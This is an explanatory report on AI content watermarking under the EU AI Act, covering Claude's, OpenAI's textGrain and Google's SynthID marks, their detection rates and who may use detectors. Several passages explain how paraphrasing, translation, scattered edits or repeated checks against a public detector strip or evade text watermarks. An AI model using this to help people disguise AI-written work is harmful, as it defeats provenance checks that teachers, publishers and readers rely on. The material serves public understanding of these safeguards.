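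A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it will therefore hand in watermarked work. But if Claude writes an essay in English and another company's program translates it into Polish, Claude's watermark will probably disappear, because none of Claude's words remain. Anthropic lists translation among the reasons Claude's text may carry no detectable mark.

### Do honest users bear the cost?

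In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), editor Mike Masnick writes that most critics are upset about the wrong thing. He isn't much concerned about the choice of words, because people who let AI write for them have already given up that choice. He has no sympathy for those who fear they can no longer cheat. He worries about people who use AI sensibly, as he does when he has it review and criticise his own articles.

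He argues that there are many degrees of AI use, but a watermark shows only whether AI was used at all. Many people are hostile to any use of AI, he says, and will use the watermark to accuse others of cheating. Gruber and Padolsey add that anyone who sets out to deceive can have a second AI system rewrite the text. On this view, translators and careful revisers come under suspicion while people who cheat avoid detection.

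Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* is largely correct about evasion, but it goes too far in suggesting that a few simple word substitutions would be enough. Anthropic expects some of the watermark to survive light editing, and the research that Nemecek and colleagues review supports this. Removing the watermark takes a thorough paraphrase, which another chatbot can produce in seconds.

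Masnick's description of who will come under suspicion is less convincing. Someone who, like Masnick, asks Claude for criticism and then makes the changes himself hands in words that Claude didn't choose. Having a few commas corrected adds hardly any risk. People who don't use AI are better off with a watermark than with the classifiers that many schools already have, which can flag their writing because of its style. The United Nations University notes that false positives on unmarked human writing are less likely than people tend to assume.

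Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, rejects the comparison with a scarlet letter because the strength of the watermark may indicate how much of a text Claude wrote, and not only whether it was involved. But the strength also depends on how much freedom of word choice the subject leaves. In the simplified calculation, an essay whose second half Claude rewrote, with two equally likely words at each step, has an average score of 0.5625. An essay that Claude wrote entirely has the same score if its subject left half as much freedom of choice. A teacher who saw only the score couldn't tell whether Claude had rewritten half of an essay or written all of it.

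The best answer to Masnick is that the watermark is only evidence that Claude chose many of the words, which is true of a translated or heavily revised text. Whether the author did anything wrong depends on what the school, employer or publisher allowed. If a student may use Claude to translate and has declared it, a detected watermark only confirms the declaration. Readers' interests also count. The Next Web quotes Aadit Sheth, who runs The Narrative Company, as arguing that readers should be able to tell whether the words reflect a person's thinking.

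This answer works only if the people who receive a positive result understand it, and Masnick argues that many won't. There is little experience so far to show who is right. He wrote in August that hostile readers had "been handed a detector", but Anthropic hadn't released one, and in December it was still limiting access to approved organisations. Educational organisations are among those that can apply, so the first test of his prediction may come from schools and universities.

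## OpenAI's ChatGPT: marking in the EU, with published detection rates

OpenAI limits ChatGPT's watermark to the EU and has published figures on how often its detector finds the watermark. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide but has published no error rates. OpenAI had a text watermark several years before the law required one but did not release it.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI didn't release the prototype that Aaronson described in 2022. It also developed an AI-text classifier but shelved it in 2023 "due to its low rate of accuracy", according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

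On 4 August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year and the company had debated it internally for about two years. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes the remark "It's just a matter of pressing a button," which one person familiar with the project made to the newspaper.

The newspaper had also seen the results of two surveys from April 2023. In one, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world favoured an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the extract that the programmer Willison (2024) published. In the other, about a third of the ChatGPT users surveyed said a watermark would put them off.

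OpenAI responded the same day by updating a post from May 2024. It confirmed that the watermark existed and explained its caution about releasing it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024) recounts. The watermark worked well after small changes to the text, including some paraphrasing, but poorly after wholesale changes such as translation, and OpenAI called it "trivial" to get round.

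OpenAI also feared that the tool could treat some groups unfairly, especially non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. Claude's watermark raises the same problem. Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations if enough people use the detector. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million human-written texts.

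The *Wall Street Journal* put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9% for sufficiently long text, according to The Decoder. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning, because a detector can be nearly perfect on long, unaltered answers and still fail after a rewrite. The figure is of limited use unless readers know how long the text must be.

OpenAI gave priority to images and sound, which it considered riskier. In August 2026, its help page on marking still listed only those two and described marking text as a goal. On 31 July, OpenAI had similarly promised in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) to extend its marks to text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". It announced textGrain about nine weeks after making that promise.

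The technical objection of 2024 still applies, because translation and heavy rewriting defeat textGrain too. The main change is that EU law now requires marking. The law may also have weakened the commercial objection within the EU, because rival chatbots' output must be marked too, leaving users who dislike watermarks with fewer alternatives. Elsewhere, OpenAI could still lose users to an unmarked competitor. That would be a reason to limit the watermark to the EU, but the reason OpenAI gives is that a regional launch leaves it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".

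### The plan of October 2026

The plan that OpenAI published on 5 October treats its own products differently from those that other companies build on its models.

| Where the text comes from | Watermark |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, on free and paid plans | On for "eligible" text, starting over the following weeks |
| ChatGPT and Codex outside the EU | None by default |
| OpenAI's API, anywhere in the world | Available for some models from 5 October, but off unless the customer turns it on |
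| OpenAI's models on other companies' cloud services | An option, planned for the following weeks |

Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say which API models support the watermark or what makes an answer from ChatGPT or Codex "eligible". One criterion may be the kind of output, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty. In Codex, a programming tool, the mark would therefore matter mainly for explanations and other prose.

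The API option shifts responsibility to OpenAI's customers. If a start-up in Lyon builds an essay-writing app on one of the supported models and doesn't change the setting, its essays will carry no watermark. As the provider of the finished system, the start-up has to comply with Article 50(2). If its chosen model doesn't support the watermark, it must switch models or mark the text another way.

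A teacher therefore can't assume that all text from OpenAI's models is marked, even within the EU. Whether an essay is marked may depend on whether it came from the ChatGPT website or from a study app that runs on the same model.

OpenAI hasn't said whether textGrain will become the default worldwide (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector.

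OpenAI also promised to release the technology as open source and to add details to its technical report "in the coming weeks". The release would let outsiders repeat OpenAI's tests on other models, as Nemecek and colleagues did with Google's published software, but they couldn't check ChatGPT essays for the mark, since OpenAI would keep its key.

It is uncertain how far the rollout has gone. On 13 October, TechRadar's *ChatGPT will soon start secretly watermarking its answers* described the watermark as still to come. Hamamoto (2026) could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users when he revised *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* on 6 November. It is also unclear whether OpenAI completed the rollout by 2 December, when the grace period for older systems ended, and whether it has updated the technical report or released the code.

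The missing rollout date makes negative detector results hard to interpret for essays from the autumn of 2026. A student in Paris who used ChatGPT in late October may have received text with or without a watermark, so a negative result couldn't distinguish an unmarked ChatGPT essay from the student's own work.

### How textGrain picks a word

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) gives the clearest independent account of the method. Like the watermarks from Google and Anthropic, textGrain works while the model is writing and leaves the average probability of every word unchanged. It differs from them in how much randomness remains once the key is fixed.

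At each token, the program works through four steps:

1. It uses the key and the preceding text to sort the vocabulary into a few groups. It also sets up a table with one row for each group and several columns, gives every cell a random-looking score, and selects one column.
2. It spreads the model's probabilities over the table. Each row must add up to the probability that the model gave that group, and all columns must have the same total.
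3. Within these limits, it moves probability towards the cells with high scores, but only up to a set amount.
4. It draws a group according to the selected column, and then a token from that group in the model's original proportions.

The weather sentence that breaks off after "cold and" can serve as an example. Suppose the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a 50% chance each, the two words fall into different groups, and the table has two columns. With no watermark, each cell would hold 25%. If the scores favour "overcast" in column A and "grey" in column B, the program might arrive at this table:

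| | Column A | Column B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| grey | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If the program selects column A, "overcast" has 35 of that column's 50 points, or a 70% chance. In column B it has a 30% chance. Li Xiang used these odds to explain the method to *China Science Daily*. Since the program selects each column half the time, "overcast" still has a 50% chance overall.

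The limit in the third step is the "entropy budget", the share of the randomness in the model's word choice that the key may use up. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice at 70% to 30% has about 0.88 bits, so the table above uses about 12% of the available entropy. With a budget of 100%, the key would fully determine which of the two words the model picks. The 70% figure comes from a simplified explanation, so it doesn't show what budget OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

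A smaller budget keeps answers more varied. Under Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding words fully determine the next token, and as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee note, the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. With textGrain, thirty students who enter the same prompt for an essay on friendship can get different essays, even with the same key, because each word choice is still partly random.

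To check a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the groups, scores and columns. For each token, it looks up the score of the token's group in the selected column and converts that score into a number *y* between 0 and 1. If the text has no watermark, *y* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The detector then adds up −log(1 − *y*) over all tokens. The sum averages 1 per token in unwatermarked text and more in watermarked text, because the program favoured cells with high scores.

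### Tests of quality

OpenAI compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers on standard AI benchmarks. The scores were similar, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

Benchmarks of this kind mostly test whether a model's answers are correct, so they would show if a watermark made ChatGPT worse at answering questions. But they provide little evidence about Gruber's complaint, which concerns clarity and the choice between near-synonyms. The mathematical guarantee about average probabilities, which textGrain shares with SynthID-Text, is a better response to that complaint.

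### How often the detector finds the watermark

OpenAI's figures are based on a detector with a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports most of them, and Hamamoto, citing TechCrunch, reports the result for a 10% change.

| Text | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | about 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | about 95% |
| Mathematics | "substantially lower" |
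| After replacing 10% of the words with synonyms | about 66%, down from about 92% |
| After changing 25% of the words | 17% |

The detector misses about one in five psychology passages at 200 tokens, the length at which the Code of Practice begins to require a watermark, and one in twenty at 400 tokens.

If every passage carried an equally strong signal, a detector that found 80% of marked passages at 200 tokens would find about 98% at 400. The actual improvement is slightly smaller, probably because some passages leave the model little choice of words. The same explanation likely applies to the larger shortfall in the independent test of SynthID-Text.

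OpenAI attributes the lower detection rates for mathematics to less flexibility in word choice, but the text of its announcement gives no percentages. A physics teacher whose students hand in both prose and calculation can infer only that the rate for such work is probably lower than the rate for psychology.

The 1% rate is also a target, and it depends on human writing producing independent, random-looking scores in the detector. Text that often repeats the same phrases may not produce such scores. A university would want to see the rate the detector achieves on real student writing.

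### The comparison with SynthID-Text

OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded the performance of other approaches we tested", including SynthID-Text. As Rijo notes, OpenAI published no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell whether textGrain performed much better or only as well, or whether the result depends on the length or subject of the texts.

In independent tests, Nemecek and colleagues measured detection rates for SynthID-Text of 39% at 200 tokens and less than 60% at 400, compared with OpenAI's figures of 80% and 95%. The gap doesn't confirm OpenAI's claim, because Nemecek and colleagues tested other models on a wide range of questions, while OpenAI's figures come from its own tests on one subject.

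Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, of the University of Pennsylvania, compared textGrain with other watermarks in theory. For very long texts, they calculated when even the best possible detector could tell watermarked writing from ordinary writing. This depends on the share of the text that still carries the watermark after editing and on how unpredictable the model's output is, which they measure as the probability that it writes a token other than its most likely one.

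If editing halves the surviving share, textGrain and Aaronson's scheme both need about four times as much text. Predictable subjects, which leave less freedom of choice, affect the two schemes differently. When that freedom halves, Aaronson's scheme needs about twice as much text with the best possible detector, while textGrain again needs four times as much. A subject with a tenth of the freedom would require ten times as much text for Aaronson's scheme and a hundred times as much for textGrain.

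Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute textGrain's weakness to the limited number of columns in its table. With more columns and a large enough entropy budget, textGrain becomes easier to detect. A key with less influence leaves a weaker trace, but the entropy budget alone doesn't explain the weakness, because they constructed a simple watermark that preserves just as much randomness and remains detectable in cases where textGrain doesn't.

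They also found that the detector could be improved. With a fixed number of columns, adding up the scores is good enough to find the watermark wherever a long text makes that possible. But as a text gets longer, the chance of missing the watermark falls more slowly than it could. They propose a different test that uses the same scores. If it works as well on essays as in theory, OpenAI could find its watermark in more texts, including those already generated, without changing how ChatGPT writes.

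None of this contradicts OpenAI's claim about SynthID-Text, which the theoretical comparison didn't include. Like textGrain, the one-round version of Google's tournament needs four times as much text for detection when the signal is half as strong.

### Why editing has such a large effect

Although three quarters of the words are still ChatGPT's, the detection rate falls to 17%, partly because changing one token also disturbs the pattern at the next few, as in the example of the altered medical answer. Both the green-list method and Aaronson's scheme depend on preceding tokens in this way, according to *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023).

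Suppose each score depends on a token and the four before it, as in the default setting of SynthID-Text. This is an illustration, not a description of textGrain. A score survives only if all five tokens are unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, each token has a 75% chance of staying the same, and the chance that five in a row do so is

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%

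So about three quarters of the tokens remain, but only about a quarter of the scores still carry a signal. The other scores become random, and the detector includes them in the total anyway.

The next table applies this arithmetic to a passage that the detector would find 92% of the time before editing, at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column shows how long the passage would have to be, compared with the original, for the detector to reach 92% again.

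| Tokens changed | Scores that survive | Detection rate | Length needed for 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | the same |
| 5% | 77% | 71% | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 59% | 45% | 2.9 times |
| 25% | 24% | 7% | 18 times |

The detection rate falls faster than the number of surviving scores because the detector finds the watermark only when the scores' total is above a fixed threshold. A few changes can push a passage that was just above the threshold below it, while a very long passage can lose more of its total and stay above. A 3,000-word dissertation chapter could therefore remain detectable after revisions that would hide the watermark in a 300-word answer.

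OpenAI's detection rates fell less than those in the illustrative table. The rate was 66% after a 10% change, compared with 45% in the table, and 17% after a 25% change, compared with 7%. If both tests started from 92%, the published rates would fit a scheme in which each score depends on three or four tokens better than one in which it depends on five. This inference is rough because it assumes that all the passages had equally strong watermarks and that the edits fell at random. OpenAI also counted changes by word, and a word can contain several tokens.

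Detection also depends on the length of the passages, which neither Rijo's headline nor Hamamoto's summary gives. The starting rate of 92% lies between OpenAI's results for 200 and 400 tokens of psychology text, so the passages may have been roughly that long if the subject was similar. In that case, the 17% rate applies to a page or less, and the mark would be detected more often in longer essays with the same proportion of changes.

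Detection also depends on where the changes are. Suppose a student rewrites one 100-token paragraph of a 400-token passage and leaves the rest alone. In the five-token illustration, this destroys the scores of those 100 tokens and of the next four, so 74% of the scores survive and the detection rate is about 67%. If the student instead spreads the same number of changes throughout the passage, the rate is 7%, although three quarters of the tokens are still ChatGPT's in both cases.

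Designers could make a watermark more durable by computing each score from fewer preceding tokens, so that each edit disturbs fewer scores. But short sequences recur more often, which makes the writing more repetitive and gives outsiders more examples to learn the pattern from.

Rewording a whole text affects the watermark less predictably than changing a set share of its words. A paraphrase usually keeps some names, technical terms and short phrases from the original, and word sequences left intact still carry part of the watermark. In a long text, these sequences can add up.

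According to Rijo, translating the text removes most of the pattern. If hardly any of ChatGPT's tokens remain, the detector would flag the translation about as often as any unwatermarked text, which is about once in a hundred at OpenAI's target rate.

The outcome may differ if ChatGPT itself produces the translation. Anthropic marks Claude's translations even though the European Commission's guidelines don't require it, but OpenAI hasn't said whether translations by ChatGPT count as "eligible". Until it does, a student who writes an essay in Polish and uses ChatGPT to translate it into English can't know whether the result will carry a watermark.

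## Images, audio and video: signed metadata and invisible marks

A provider can hide a signal in at most 200 places in a 200-token answer, and in many of them only one word fits. A 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image consists of about three million numbers from 0 to 255, which set the red, green and blue levels of each pixel. Nobody will notice if one of these numbers changes from 131 to 132, so a provider can spread a signal across all of them. Audio and video files also hold far more detail than people notice.

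In a very simple scheme, the key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of the three million numbers, and the program adds these values to the picture. To check a picture, the detector subtracts the average from every number, multiplies each result by the key's +1 or −1, and adds up the products. Without a watermark, the products nearly cancel out, leaving a total about 89,000 away from zero if the numbers typically differ from their average by 50. The watermark adds 3.1 million, roughly 35 times as much. In the earlier text example with 100 free word choices, the watermark's contribution was four times the random variation.

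Resizing or rotating the picture defeats this scheme, because the numbers no longer line up with the key. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind instead trained two neural networks together. The first makes small changes to a picture, and the second has to recognise them. Between the two, the training software alters the pictures at random, for example by cropping or compressing them. Training tries to minimise

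average of (errors on altered pictures with the mark + errors on altered pictures without it)

while keeping the visible difference between the original and the marked picture below a set limit. A higher limit would make the mark more durable but easier to see.

SynthID-Text leaves the average odds of every word unchanged, but the image version always alters the picture slightly. Gowal and colleagues therefore tested whether people could see the difference by having team members compare marked and unmarked versions of a picture side by side and try to pick the marked one. They aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. Logos, black-and-white photographs and slow colour gradients were among the hardest pictures to mark invisibly.

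The program works on finished pictures, regardless of which model made them, so Google can use one kind of mark for all its image models and offer it to other companies.

In Google's own tests, the detector for the version it offers to partners found 99.72% of marked pictures after the most damaging everyday edits, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The best rival found 83.37%. OpenAI's text detector finds about 66% of passages after 10% of the words are changed, at a false positive rate of 1%. However, the image test covered ordinary edits such as cropping, compression and colour changes. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security against deliberate attacks is impossible.

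### One picture, from ChatGPT to a social media post

Since May 2026, OpenAI has given images generated by ChatGPT both a SynthID watermark and Content Credentials. It makes sense to add the watermark first, because the credentials include a hash of the file, which would no longer match if the pixels were changed afterwards.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper from the coalition behind the standard, describes what goes into the credential:

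1. The software writes a set of statements, called assertions. For the station picture, they give the time, the tool and a standard code for media made entirely by a trained model. Another assertion contains the hash.
2. It lists the assertions in a single record, the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the signer should have.

If someone later changes the sky with another tool that supports the standard, that tool adds a second signed record, which refers to the first picture and describes the edit. The standard has a separate code for photographs that AI has only partly altered, and the record can specify which area changed and include the prompt.

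A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed these statements, and that neither the statements nor the picture has changed since. A list of trusted signers links the key to a company. But the signature doesn't prove that the statements are true, as C2PA (2025) emphasises. The European Broadcasting Union found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated image after someone photographed it on a screen (EBU, 2026). Google's Pixel phones can sign photographs as they take them, so a photograph of the flooded-station image on a screen could have a genuine camera credential and no detectable watermark. The credential would accurately record that a camera took the photograph, even though the station never flooded.

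A screenshot doesn't keep the credential, and posting the original file often removes it too. The *Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's generator Sora to eight platforms, and none kept the credential or let users see it, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube gave any indication of where the clip came from.

The watermark may survive both, since it is part of the pixels. A friend who saves the picture from the platform can upload it to a checker and may still get a positive result. OpenAI's checking service for developers reports the two marks separately. The sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows a trusted credential and no detected watermark, whereas a screenshot would probably show a detected watermark and no credential.

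If a checker finds neither mark, the picture could still be AI-generated. Its maker may have used a model that doesn't add marks, or someone may have stripped the metadata and edited the picture heavily. Images that ChatGPT produced before May 2026 don't have the watermark. A missing credential isn't a sign of tampering, because many genuine photographs never had one.

Even a positive result may not show whether AI generated a file or only edited it. Google's checker reports that AI "edited or generated" a file, so a real photograph of a minister may get the same result as an invented one if someone used Gemini to tidy the background. Signed metadata, if still attached, could distinguish the two, which is a good reason to use it alongside an invisible mark.

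### What each company attaches, and who can check it

| Company | Marks on files | Free public checker |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images: Content Credentials and SynthID; audio: SynthID since July 2026 | Images, audio and PDFs, for OpenAI's marks only |
| Google | Images, audio and video: SynthID; Content Credentials from a growing number of tools | Images, audio and video, for SynthID marks from four companies |
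| Anthropic | Content Credentials on supported files, such as PNG, JPG and SVG | Files with a credential from Claude |

Although OpenAI earlier added Content Credentials to Sora's clips, its help page lists no marks for video. OpenAI also doesn't list video among the files its public tool supports.

Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. People could already check files in the Gemini app, and on 6 October Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in, as Rijo reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. For audio and video, it shows which segments have the mark, which helps if someone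 has inserted a few sentences in a cloned voice into a real speech.

A user can therefore check one upload for marks from four companies, whereas a text detector covers only one provider's watermark. But the site can't identify all AI-generated content. In May, Google named the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among those adopting SynthID, yet the site doesn't list it, so finding no mark doesn't rule out that a voice was cloned with ElevenLabs software.

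Public access also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture until the checker no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries as one defence. Google's site has daily limits, bans automated bulk checks, and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours.

Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only the credential. It runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. The company's support page mentions no watermark in images, although signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to use both signed metadata and watermarks. A screenshot of a chart Claude drew may therefore carry no mark. This matters less for deepfakes, because Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images or video.

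Other companies use their own marks. Meta has a watermark called Content Seal and a public checker. According to the EBU, the checker failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping in a Reuters test in July. TikTok has released a preview of a checker for content made with the AI tools of its owner, ByteDance.

In August 2026, the publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detection tools from 13 companies that generate images, video or sound. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies had no dedicated public tool. The other six had one, but only one of those tools recognised every test image from its own company. Indicator said the missing tools appeared to breach current law, but EU law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. California's AI Transparency Act, which applies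 to providers with at least a million users, had no such delay.

### What platforms do with the marks

A social media platform can read a credential during upload and show its own label, even if it then discards the metadata. TikTok began doing this in May 2024, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). It now also adds an invisible watermark to uploads that have Content Credentials, according to Billo's guide for advertisers, *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026). The watermark could preserve some record of an upload's origin when another user downloads it. TikTok and YouTube also let creators declare AI content.

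In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. For its March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
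| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Much of the failure came from platforms reading only some kinds of metadata. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the standards body whose codes these companies use, explains what each platform missed. OpenAI and Google put the code for AI-generated media inside a Content Credential, while Meta put it in an ordinary metadata field. LinkedIn read the credentials but not Meta's field, and Instagram apparently read the field but not the credentials. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's more complex version of the credential. So LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' files, which fits their score of 67%.

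Platforms could fix this quickly by reading both formats. That would help less with files that had lost their metadata before upload. For those, a platform would have to look for the watermark.

These tests counted visible labels, so they don't show how often the watermark survived in the posted copies. They also predate the EU duty and OpenAI's adoption of SynthID, and the results may have improved since. Posts by ordinary users may also lack labels because the users chose tools that don't add marks, or removed the marks. In 2025, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the posts with AI-generated imagery in TikTok's search results. On Instagram the share was 23%, but only 13 posts in that sample had such imagery.

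### Do marks reduce deception?

The AI Act's concern with deception applies most directly to deepfakes. Deployers must visibly label them for the public, but a fraudster won't. A newsroom or platform can use the hidden mark to identify the fake without the publisher's cooperation.

A mark can catch a fraudster's fake only if the fraudster used a tool that adds marks and left them intact. Someone planning a serious deception can run an open-weight image model at home without a watermarking program. Marks are more likely to catch careless fakes, jokes that others repost as news, and fakes made by people who don't know that their tool adds a watermark. These could still be a large share of the deepfakes that people see, but the platform tests don't measure that share.

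Uuk summarises a Politico report in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge pointed to evidence that engagement with media drops significantly once people know AI made it. Lower engagement may slow the spread of a fake, but it doesn't show that fewer people believe it, since someone can believe an image without clicking on it.

Patchy labelling might mislead people who assume that unlabelled pictures are real. If half the pictures in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of those, 40% of the unlabelled pictures are still AI-generated. At LinkedIn's and Pinterest's labelling rate of 67%, the figure is about 25%. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist whom Indicator interviewed, warned that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust".

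Signing genuine photographs could also help when people dismiss real pictures as fake. In May 2026, Google said Instagram would start labelling photographs and videos that carry a camera's Content Credentials, including those from Pixel phones. A photographer who took a picture of a real flood would then have evidence of its origin, provided the credential reached Instagram intact.

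## Who can check a text: the state of the detectors in December 2026

Anyone can upload a picture to Google's or OpenAI's website to check it for a mark. On 2 December 2026, when the grace period for older systems ended, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered the public no similar tool for text. That day, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, an article for the news site EUobserver, that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether a text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, who designed OpenAI's first text watermark, told the site he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to detect the marks.

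In his August post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson had been more hopeful. Academic colleagues had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were using AI to cheat. Google's watermark was of limited use to them because Google restricted who could check for it, but he understood that anyone would be able to check for Claude's.

### What the Code promises, and the exception for text

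Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice promise to mark AI-generated content and provide a detector for their marks. The detector must be free, and open to the general public wherever the public may come across the content. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use if the detector is expensive to run, but may never charge schools, universities, researchers, journalists or the authorities.

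A company can let others check for its mark by publishing a specification for a detector, supplying a detector program, or running the check as an online service. The first two work well for signed metadata, because anyone can verify a signature without the private key that produced it. They work poorly for today's text watermarks, because anyone who extracted the secret key from a downloaded detector could forge the watermark. In practice, people have to send the text to the company to have it checked.

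When a school sends students' work to a company's detector, the Code's privacy rules apply. The company may use the text only to look for marks, apart from narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards. It must say whether the result rests on a watermark, metadata or something else. Users can ask for a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the text. The record would help in a dispute over which version of an essay someone had tested, though it wouldn't show that the result was right.

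For watermarks in free-form text, however, signatories may limit detector access to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need". The drafters' reason is that these detectors are less reliable and may give misleading results. Educational and research organisations count as experts, as do the media, fact-checkers, regulators, the police and civil society groups. Signatories can therefore refuse access to parents, ordinary readers and students who want to check their own essays.

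The restriction is meant to end once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art, but the Code sets neither a date nor an error rate for this, so a company could justify keeping its detector closed for years. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, under which providers should make detection available to the people who may come across the content.

The exception applies only "to the extent that" detection is less reliable. This leaves room for a compromise, such as a public detector that refuses short passages. Refusing them would reduce missed watermarks but not false positives, which depend on the detector's threshold.

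### Three companies, no public text detector

| | Who may check a text | What the detector reports | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eligible organisations, including educational ones; selected companies checking their own Claude output | Whether the text carries Claude's watermark | None |
| OpenAI | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Whether the text carries an OpenAI watermark | Detection rates for some kinds of text, at a target false positive rate of 1% |
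| Google | No public access; a text check for Google Cloud is in development | Not announced | None for a Gemini text detector |

In mid-August, Anthropic was already marking Claude's text but had not released a detector to anyone. By 3 December it had one in "private preview", a limited release before general availability, and organisations could apply through a form. Anthropic plans to widen access "over time" but gives no date. Its list of eligible groups follows the Code's, and it is unclear how far eligibility extends beyond Europe. The list specifies the EU only for civil society groups, so a college in Chicago might qualify, but Anthropic doesn't promise this. If Anthropic turned the college down, the college would have no way to check its students' essays for Claude's watermark.

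OpenAI opened applications for access to its detector on 5 October and decides them case by case, according to Rijo. The detector doesn't identify the user or reveal any prompts. OpenAI hasn't named schools among the organisations it will approve. But as a signatory of the Code, it has promised access to verified experts, who under the Code include educational organisations. A university that OpenAI rejected could cite that promise.

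Google offered a text check to some outsiders before the law required one. Its 2025 announcement of the checking website, *SynthID Detector*, listed text, images, audio and video as things people could upload. Journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. The version Google opened to everyone in October 2026 does not check text. The checks built into Gemini, Search and Chrome also cover only images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*.

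Google has published its SynthID-Text detector as open-source software. Developers can use it to check text that they watermarked with their own model and key, but it can't check Gemini's text without Gemini's key, which is secret. Google Cloud has a detection service for images in private preview, but Google has given no release date for the text version.

It is unclear whether any of the testers from 2025 can still check text. If no outside expert can, Google isn't keeping its promise under the Code, and since 2 December the grace period no longer covers its older systems.

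### Should everyone have a detector?

Bill Gurley, an investor, argued in August that if only Anthropic can read the watermark, the company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Anthropic responded by promising a free detection service that anyone could use, The Next Web reported. The private preview is much more limited than the service Anthropic promised.

Gurley's objection matters in practice to anyone whose text a detector has flagged. Without access to the detector, they can't repeat the test, try another passage, or find out how it treats things they wrote before Claude existed. Public access would also let outsiders measure the false positive rate, for example by running the detector on thousands of newspaper articles from 2015, which can't contain Claude's watermark, and counting how many it flags. Approved researchers can already do this, but the company decides whom to approve.

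A teacher who can't get access to a watermark detector may fall back on an AI-text classifier. Aaronson mostly sends his colleagues to one called Pangram, which guesses from a text's style whether AI wrote it. The Code's drafters judged that tools like these, which work without a mark, were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

The companies say they restrict access mainly because people could misread the results. OpenAI describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations, and says it keeps its detector off the public web because the tool can miss watermarks and produce false positives.

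Repeated testing makes false positives a bigger problem than a rate of 1% suggests. Suppose someone dislikes a columnist and runs twenty of her articles through a public detector. She wrote all of them without AI. If the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The critic can then publish that one result and leave out the other nineteen. A university can ban this kind of selection, but nobody can impose a ban on the public.

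A public detector would also help people hide their use of AI. At present, someone who edits a watermarked text can't tell when they have changed enough. In the earlier example of a 400-token answer with a simple watermark, bringing an average text below the threshold took more than 40 scattered changes. With a public detector, a student could check after every ten changes and would typically be finished after five checks. Daily limits on checks would do little to stop this, although they would hinder an attacker who needed thousands of automated queries to work out the watermark's pattern.

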